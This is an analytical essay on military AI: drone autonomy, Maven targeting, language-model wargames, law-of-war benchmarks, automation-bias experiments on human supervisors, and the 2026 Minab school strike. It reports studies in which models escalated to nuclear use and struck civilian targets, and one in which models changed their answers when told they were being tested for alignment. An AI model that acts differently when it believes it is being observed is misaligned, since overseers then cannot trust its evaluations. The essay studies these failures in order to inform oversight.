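A simulator never matches a real drone exactly, and a network can learn to depend on the simulator's errors. The team therefore varied the simulated drone's properties from flight to flight, in many cases by 40 or 50 percent, so that the network had to handle motors and air resistance that were new to it. The network then flew the real drone without further training, issuing 500 commands a second. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and in that time the network issues 100 commands. No supervisor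 can check decisions at that rate, so human control has to rely on limits set beforehand.

Finishing times in the simulator closely matched those on the real track, but crash rates did not. Errors in the camera-based position estimates, which the simulator left out, caused some of the real crashes. Armies that test weapons in simulation could likewise predict well how fast a weapon does its job but misjudge how often it goes wrong.

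The team also had to choose between speed and reliability, and in a race it is sensible to risk some failed flights for a faster time. Its most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights, with times of around 23 seconds. The network that won the time trial was about six seconds faster and completed five of seven flights.

The drone handled small changes to the task poorly. It could not detect other drones, so in a race between four autonomous drones it flew into another and finished third. Its vision system also depends heavily on the gates being rectangular, whereas people adapt to new shapes without training.

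In a January 2026 rematch, Minchan Kim, a South Korean champion, beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute 5–4 (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that the drone flew the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds. But it clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. One of its developers said that the drone, unlike a person, cannot recover in mid-flight, and that lighting it has not trained for can disturb its camera. Months earlier, in *On Your Own* (2025), the same institute had recorded 5.60 seconds for its drone against 5.04 for a human pilot, so the gap in speed is closing quickly.

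### Recognising targets

A racing drone looks for one kind of object and has a map of where each one is, while a targeting system has to find hidden military lorries and tell them apart from civilian ones.

The best-known comparison with people concerns Maven, the US military's software for finding objects in imagery. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and around 30 percent in snow. These figures are nearly three years old, and image recognition has improved a good deal since, so they don't establish how today's systems compare with analysts. The drop in snow still shows how far an average can mislead, since a commander who knew only the 60 percent figure would have expected about twice the accuracy Maven achieved in those conditions.

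The usual remedy is more varied training data. Bahnam and colleagues trained their gate detector on 500 real pictures and 3,500 artificial ones, made by pasting gates onto other backgrounds and randomly altering the colours, light and noise. This works for conditions the engineers think to include, but in war the enemy will look for conditions they have not thought of.

A single accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter most to civilians. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles drive through a district, 20 of them carrying rockets, and that a system recognises 90 percent of the rocket lorries and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the other vehicles. It flags 18 rocket lorries and 49 harmless vehicles, so nearly three quarters of its proposed targets are wrong. The same pattern appears whenever real targets are rare. The system would look excellent in a trial where half of the vehicles carried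 rockets. A comparison with analysts therefore needs the rates of both false alarms and correct identifications, measured in a mix of traffic like that of the actual war.

### Crisis games

Language models, unlike vision systems, read a description of a situation and recommend what to do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American contracts to use these models in military planning, including one for Thunderforge, a system meant to draft operation plans and test them in automated wargames.

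In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. The models could choose actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

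That experiment did not compare the models with people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the scenario's framing strongly affected their choices.

Payne's own study covers newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent accidents.

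| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, both times through the accident rule |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but did so in every game with a deadline, so a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought it cautious.

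Payne's games had no human players, so they are not evidence that people would have done better. Some of the aggression may also come from the set-up, since Payne gave one side a risk-tolerant leader and every game had a winner. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use when models answered single questions. The team, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but chose either to threaten or to use them in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model.

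Payne's result is higher partly because it counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2 percent chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's 64 percent, so the rivalry itself probably drives models to escalate, as each side responds to the other's last move.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who consults such a system once can't know whether it would give the same advice if asked again. The study has no human answers to the same questions, and experts might disagree with one another just as much. But a single expert would probably not switch between nuclear and conventional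 threats just because someone repeated the question.

### Law-of-war tests

Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' design to study targeting, running 30 simulations of an air war with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six nations for 14 turns, and each nation could pick three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five military targets, five targets with both military and civilian uses, such as railway stations, and five purely civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

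Gemini struck at least one civilian target in about a sixth of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Llama in two thirds. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4 percent of a maximum of 252 actions. An officer who ordered strikes on civilians at that rate would face a court martial, and leaving a refugee camp alone requires no legal judgement. The expected civilian harm per strike on civilian and dual-use targets also rose, from 16.5 casualties in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall took the casualty figures from a few past attacks and treats them only as a relative measure.

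Those three models are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Military lawyers listed the legal constraints in each scenario, and the compliance score is the share of these constraints that a model's recommendation respected.

| Model | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
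| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop. They often approved attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. The large models mostly failed in subtler ways, for example by misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed. Disproportionate force was the most common violation overall, at 38 percent, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27 percent. This fits the legal analysis, in which proportionality leaves the most to judgement.

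Models that more often named the relevant legal constraint also complied more often, so Li and colleagues think the main problem is failure to identify the relevant rule. If so, software that lists the protected sites near a target could help a human supervisor as well as a model. Refusals were a poor guide to legal skill. The three leading commercial models all refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet Union, even though the violence was comparable.

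The models also made worse tactical decisions in urban scenarios than in open country. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in urban scenarios, while DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 0.85 to 0.64. The models performed much worse when the testers removed part of the information, as happens in war.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Three of the nine language models that the study tested also did the scoring, using the lawyers' checklists. The checklists turn proportionality into a comparison with past cases, so a high score means agreement with a few lawyers about precedents. Li and colleagues did not give the scenarios to human officers, so it is unknown whether a tired staff would score above or below 92 percent.

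### The weight that models give to civilians

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to measuring how models balance military success against civilian harm. Chupilkin asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Five features of the situation were set to high or low: the chance of success, public support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Because everything else stayed the same, the ratings show how much each feature affected the models' willingness to start a war.

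Chupilkin then repeated the experiment, adding one sentence to tell the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell in every model. The balance between success and civilian harm also shifted.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a high chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
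| Effect of many civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Models for which success mattered most | 17 | 8 |
| Models for which civilian victims mattered most | 3 | 12 |

The effects are measured in standard deviations of each model's own answers to account for the smaller spread of ratings in the second condition. With the sentence, civilian victims counted about 1.1 times as much as success, up from about 0.7 times without it. Most of that change came from a smaller weight on success, and the increase in the weight on civilian victims was too small to distinguish from chance.

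The experiment concerned starting a war and used words instead of numbers, so it does not show how many deaths a model would accept to destroy one lorry. But it suggests that these models do not weigh military advantage against civilian harm in a fixed way. If a legal review made its purpose obvious, reviewers might approve a system that weighs the two differently in the field. They could reduce this risk by testing with prompts that look like ordinary operational traffic and comparing the answers with those from an announced test.

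### What a reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning worked well in racing because finishing times determine who won. A simulator can also score whether a missile hit a lorry. But the commander in the earlier example needed an exchange rate to choose between the bridge and the fuel dump. A simulator cannot calculate that rate, so a person has to write it into the reward. A high score then shows that the system has learned to follow the designer's formula, but it is not evidence that the formula is right.

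A badly chosen formula can favour attacks over restraint. Suppose a training program gives a weapon 1 point for hitting a lawful target and nothing for holding fire. Any chance of a lawful hit then makes shooting worthwhile. If the designers subtract *P* points for an unlawful hit, and the target is lawful with probability *p*, shooting scores better than holding fire when

*p* > *P* ÷ (1 + *P*)

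With a penalty of 1, the weapon learns to shoot when it is more than 50 percent sure. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90 percent, and a penalty of 99 raises it to 99 percent. The law requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, but it does not specify how much doubt triggers this duty, so whoever picks the penalty, *P*, decides that, perhaps without realising it.

Whether a weapon learns to wait before shooting depends on a similar setting. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, counting them as slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose a weapon is 80 percent sure that its target is lawful, and it scores 1 for a lawful hit and loses 1 for a wrongful one. Shooting at once scores 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 on average. If it waits ten seconds, it can identify the target with certainty and shoot only if the target is lawful. With a discount of 1 percent a second,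 waiting scores about 0.72 on average, so the weapon learns to wait. With a discount of 3 percent, waiting scores about 0.59, so it learns to shoot at once. Wood and Arkin both expect robots to wait because robots have no life to lose, but an engineer who raised the discount to speed up training could remove that advantage.

The reward also can't include harm that nobody records. If the simulator or the assessment after a strike misses people inside buildings, a weapon may learn that bombing houses brings a smaller penalty than bombing open streets, where cameras record every bystander. Raising the penalty for civilian deaths would then make matters worse, because it would push more attacks towards buildings, where deaths are missed.

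Li and colleagues warn that systems that learn to maximise enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition. Payne's games suggest how this could happen without anyone intending it. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four against the other models. In the games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in all eight and won six. Payne did not train the models on these results, but a developer who rewarded winning would have strengthened the behaviour that won.

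Designers can include restraint in the reward, and they can also put some choices outside it, as Arkin's governor does by blocking forbidden shots regardless of what the rest of the software outputs. Both methods require someone to foresee the harm. The Delft team added a penalty for looking away from the gates because its controller treated the position estimate as correct, and nothing else in its training encouraged it to keep the gates in view.

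### From language models to small drones

The language models in these tests learn of a hospital from the written scenario, whereas a drone has to identify one from a camera image, perhaps at dusk and through smoke. The drone's vision model does not read the rules of engagement or recommend a plan. It typically turns the image into labels with scores, such as "lorry, 0.87", which other software then uses to select an action. A large language model's high legal score is therefore no evidence that a drone will recognise a protected building. Nor does the small language models' approval of attacks on hospitals mean that a drone with a small vision model would attack them, since that depends on which labels its designers allow it to act on.

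An army could try to run a language model on the drone, but drones have little room for computers. Li and colleagues ran their three small models on a gaming laptop, where a decision took about 30 seconds. They then compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer digits. Even the most compressed versions met a five-second limit in under 15 percent of scenarios. Compression also reduced legal compliance more than tactical quality. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by about three quarters, from 31 to 7.5 percent, while its tactical quality fell by about two fifths. Tests of the full model in a data centre would not have revealed these problems, so reviewers need to test the compressed version on the hardware that soldiers will use.

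The Delft controller, by contrast, has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, with roughly 10,000 weights. The smallest language model in *WARBENCH* has about 3 billion, or 300,000 times as many, and still broke most of the legal constraints. Better small models will narrow this difference, but for now a cheap drone can carry a controller that flies at champion level but not a large language model, even one with an imperfect grasp of the law. The drone can rely on a bigger computer or a person for legal judgment while its radio link holds. If the enemy jams the link, the drone can still fly as well, but it has to choose whom to attack using only its labels.

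## Experiments on people: how well do supervisors catch a machine's errors?

The case for keeping a supervisor depends on how many of the machine's errors the supervisor catches. Testing the machine alone doesn't measure this, so researchers have given people wrong advice about simulated targets and counted how often they follow it. In some experiments, people reversed most of their decisions when a machine randomly disagreed with them. In another, trainee officers ignored the machine's advice whether it was right or wrong.

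### What a supervisor needs

To correct a machine, a supervisor needs time, information that does not come from the machine, the skill to judge that information, and the authority to refuse. For the lorry suspected of carrying rockets, that means minutes instead of seconds, the original video as well as the machine's label, practice in telling military loads from civilian ones, and a commander who will accept a refusal.

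A more capable machine tends to weaken the first three. It works faster, so fewer people can be given more targets to handle. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that a 20-person team using Maven matched targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the number of targets stays the same, each person in the smaller team handles 100 times as many. A more capable machine also combines more data than a person can read, so the supervisor comes to depend on its summary.

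Reviewers lose skill at catching errors when errors become rare. A reviewer who sees 50 proposals a day will see two or three wrong ones daily if the error rate is 5 percent, but only one every four days if it is 0.5 percent. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that people trust a machine more when it is accurate. This is reasonable, but it makes them less likely to check the one proposal that is wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

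Authority depends more on the army than on the machine. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, doctrine, command climate and the way armies evaluate officers determine whether judgement counts as a duty or as "friction to be minimized". A good machine can still weaken authority indirectly, since a commander who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row may have little patience with an officer who questions the next one. The experiments below provide little evidence about this, because their participants could disagree with the machine without annoying a superior.

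### Following wrong advice

In an early study, Cummings tested a rough decision aid for operators of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile they can redirect in flight, and found a potential for automation bias. Cummings considered it equally important to identify the tasks that the Navy should not automate.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) later examined how such aids affect responsibility. People who follow a machine's advice can put some of the blame on it, so they may feel less guilt if the decision goes wrong. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) lists this "moral buffering" among the possible causes of over-reliance.

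*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They did so 23 percent of the time.

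People's reliance on the AI rose and then fell as their background in the subject (knowledge, familiarity and experience) increased. With other factors held constant, participants with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background up to 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft.

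These figures measure how often people deferred, which was sometimes the right thing to do. Participants had also answered only 53 percent of the unhurried practice rounds correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who can't do a task loses little by taking advice on it, so the experiment is better evidence of when people defer than of how well a skilled supervisor would perform.

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants, who had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, then gave a final answer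 and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

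In the online experiment, the robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed their answer 67.9 percent of the time when a humanlike robot disagreed, and 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. They rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own 2.85, although its advice was worthless. People who felt sure of their first answer were more likely to keep it.

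Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers or imitate real targeting procedures. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing. When the image returned, they could study it for as long as they liked, but the symbol was no longer there. A supervisor who has only the machine's summary is in much the same position.

### Rejecting good advice

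Future officers did better than civilians on the aircraft test. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave it to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough detail to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

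Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). For the civilians, the description made almost no difference.

The 8.3 percent figure probably understates how many of the machine's errors cadets missed. It leaves out cases where a cadet had already made the same mistake before seeing the machine's advice, and so had nothing to switch. Even in unhurried practice, cadets misidentified 23 percent of the aircraft.

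Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. This figure probably greatly overstates how often people wrongly rejected advice, because it appears to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

Dobos and colleagues provide better evidence that people ignore useful advice. They showed 81 trainee officers in Australia short videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some videos carried labels like those of object-recognition software, some of them wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the officers' decisions, though an experiment this small could miss a moderate one.

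In one set of videos, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. For the sharper footage, the statistical results imply that trainees decided correctly about nine times in ten when it was a rifle, but only about three times in ten when it was a camera. Accurate labels had no detectable effect, even though they could have prevented many of those mistaken shots.

Both the Australian researchers and Holbrook's robot warned participants that the machine could be wrong, so a warning alone cannot explain why the Australian participants ignored the machine while Holbrook's usually deferred to it. A more likely reason is that the Australian participants could watch the stranger for themselves, while Holbrook's had only a fading memory to rely on. This is an inference, because the two groups also differed in training and task.

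The largest experiments with military personnel concern preferences between sources of information. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli participants, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was especially clear when expected collateral damage was high. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

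That finding corrects the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But a preference for human sources does not show that people catch errors. An officer who approves 80 percent of the strikes that analysts propose and 70 percent of those that software proposes trusts the software less, but may still approve too many of both.

People may also trust a machine on facts but not on values. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often doubted a robot's moral advice even when they agreed with it. One found the robot "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". This is somewhat reassuring if people are to keep judging whether civilian harm is excessive, but less so if the machine also estimates that harm, because they may accept its number without question.

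Officers of higher rank also seem to trust AI conditionally. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges in October 2023. They said they trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. Their answers are weak evidence of how they would act when reviewing a queue of targets on a screen.

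Supervisors can cause deaths by rejecting a machine's correct output as well as by accepting its errors. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own judgement.

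### A thousand targets in a day

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One reviewer working without a break has 86 seconds per target. Twenty reviewers dividing the list have about 29 minutes per target, but keeping 20 on duty around the clock takes 60 people in eight-hour shifts. If the army has only 20 reviewers and each works eight hours, they have less than 10 minutes per target.

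The table gives a rough idea of what a reviewer could check about the suspected rocket lorry in each case.

| Staff | Time per target | What the reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| One person without a break | 86 seconds | The label, the score, the map position and one still picture |
| Twenty people working eight hours each | 9.6 minutes | A short stretch of the original video and a list of protected buildings nearby |
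| Twenty people on duty at all times | 29 minutes | Video from several nights, the estimate of civilian harm, and one question to an analyst |

None of these reviewers could work through a month of intercepted calls. The averages also depend on proposals arriving evenly. If 200 arrive in one hour, 20 reviewers have six minutes for each.

Adding reviewers helps only with errors that leave some trace in the data. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposals are unlawful, and 20 of those look sound on the screen because, for example, no camera has recorded the family in the cellar. Each reviewer catches half of the other 30. One reviewer catches 15, and three who check every target separately catch about 26. Twenty reviewers would catch practically all 30 but still approve the 20 that look sound.

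Even that is optimistic, because people with the same training looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistakes. Checking every target 20 times also uses up the time the extra staff provided, so each reviewer has 86 seconds again. A second drone with a different sensor, or a call to someone who knows the street, could reveal what all 20 reviewers missed.

An army could use its reviewers' time better by giving more of it to difficult cases. Twenty people on duty around the clock provide 480 hours of review a day. If 900 of 1,000 targets are radars in open desert that need five minutes each, about four hours remain for each of the 100 targets in towns. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a similar hope that software would handle technical detail and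 leave people more time for decisions such as whether an attack complies with the law.

But if the software sorts the list, Margulies's standard has the same difficulty as before, because a market mistaken for a depot gets five minutes instead of four hours. The commentary in War on the Rocks calls a similar problem the "triage trap", in which software narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice.

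### Which remedies work?

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but they also knew more about AI, had volunteered for the study, and took the test three years later. None of the studies above assigned people at random to a training course and then counted the errors they caught. A short course might also make some people overconfident, since Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI peaked among those with a moderate background.

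*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. CSET sensibly recommends qualification standards to ensure users understand their systems, but it doesn't measure how such standards affect the number of bad targets people catch.

Researchers have tested explanations more directly, with mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between approval of human and machine recommendations. This helps if the machine is right, but it could also lead people to accept more of its errors. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple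 or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own results give some reason to doubt that thinking first helps much when people have nothing to back up their opinion. The participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

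A stronger version would give one reviewer the original video without the label and let them request new information before seeing the machine's answer. An army could also slip false proposals into the queue, with safeguards against anyone striking them, and count how many are rejected. This would measure how watchful reviewers are and give them practice with errors that have otherwise become rare. Both ideas follow from the experiments, but none of the studies above tested either on targeting staff.

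Another machine could do some of the checking faster than any person. Suppose two systems each miss 10 percent of unlawful targets. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent. If they learned from the same pictures, they may miss nearly the same targets, and the second system adds very little. The experiments on people do not show whether supervisors would become even less watchful if they knew a second machine had approved a target. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. This matters if armies use such models to plan attacks or check other software, but it has little direct bearing on a small vision network in a drone.

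The experiments offer little evidence that slowing the tempo to give reviewers more time would be enough by itself. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds combined shorter deadlines with less visible aircraft, so they do not isolate the effect of haste. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to think and still deferred to the machine. Extra time helps most when reviewers can use it to check a second source.

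Outside missile defence, armies could often spare those minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026, as quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. If software cuts a six-hour process to a few seconds, the process would still be about 12 times as fast with a 29-minute human review added.

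## The record of war: software that recommends targets

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American staff used the Maven Smart System to find and process targets. The Israeli army had used comparable software in the Gaza war that began in 2023. In both wars the software only recommended targets, and people had the formal power to refuse them.

### How Maven proposes a target

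Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone video with software. Google, its first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes two main parts of the project. The first is a set of vision models, trained by contractors on vast amounts of drone and satellite imagery, that mark people and vehicles in new footage. The second is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which shows those marks on a single display with radar data, satellite images and written reports, so that staff can track a target or study a person's daily routine.

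A proposed target can start from live sensor data or from a stored record. In drone video, a vision model might mark a lorry suspected of carrying rockets. The display puts the mark on a map beside other intelligence, such as an intercepted call from the same street, and an officer decides whether to nominate the lorry as a target. A proposal to strike a naval base usually starts from a record made years ago, which lists the base's coordinates and a label. When war approaches, staff retrieve the record, rank the base among other targets and match it with a weapon. In both cases, a commander with the necessary authority gives final approval.

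Live data is current, but it may reveal very little about who is in a lorry. A stored record can be wrong about what is at a site today, even if it holds years of intelligence.

Staff can refuse a target when they nominate it, when they choose a weapon and at final approval, but they may not have long to think. In a 2024 Bloomberg report, one targeting officer estimated that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which works out to 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

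A strike in Syria in October 2019 shows what can go wrong with live data. In the village of Barisha, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi and had most of their surveillance trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

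Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is accurate, the mistake was treating it as a threat. But nobody had noticed the vehicle without Maven, so the commander had little independent information about it and probably very little time to get any. The public learned of Maven's part in the strike only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and anyone investigating the deaths before then would not have known to ask about it.

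### The strike on the school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, began with a stored record. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building used to be inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall appeared between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). In *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*, The Times of Israel used archived copies of the school's official website to establish that it was next to the base.

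Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The investigation found that the school had gained separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack. At least some American intelligence analysts noticed these changes, but nobody added them to the military's main targeting database, which still classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

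Planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the weeks before the war, and Maven helped identify the campaign's targets, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws partly on Washington Post reporting. It is unclear whether the school was among the new locations or had been on a list since the time it was part of the base.

The platform that staff used to develop targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that senior officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* quotes a person familiar with the preliminary inquiry as saying that Central Command, which runs American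 operations in the Middle East, took the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

More recent information existed. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reproduces a satellite image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the school and what looks like new paint on its walls and grounds. Another image shows the school and the base still standing at 10.23 on the morning of the attack.

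At least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school between 10.30 and 11.30. Classes were under way, according to UN human rights experts in a United Nations transcript. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The first munition to hit the school struck the lower floor. Soon after, another struck the upper floor, where children had moved, and killed many of them.

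The mission concluded that the missile had not gone astray and that the school was the "intended point of impact". This is consistent with a mistake about what the building was. Accurate guidance does not protect civilians if the target coordinates are those of a school. The second hit also suggests that the power to cancel an attack is of little use without a view of the target. Someone watching live video might have seen children after the first explosion, but the "brief interval" between the hits would have left very little time to divert another missile.

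### Official accounts and death tolls

WRTV reported that President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, later said he was not certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), two officials had described preliminary findings by 11 March that the United States was responsible.

The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said publication was delayed because investigators had to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. In September, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the administration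 still had not directly accepted responsibility or released the Pentagon's findings. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, who may have wanted to shift the blame to another agency.

The death tolls also differ. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), which carries the UN's news report, gives the mission's estimate of how many children were killed.

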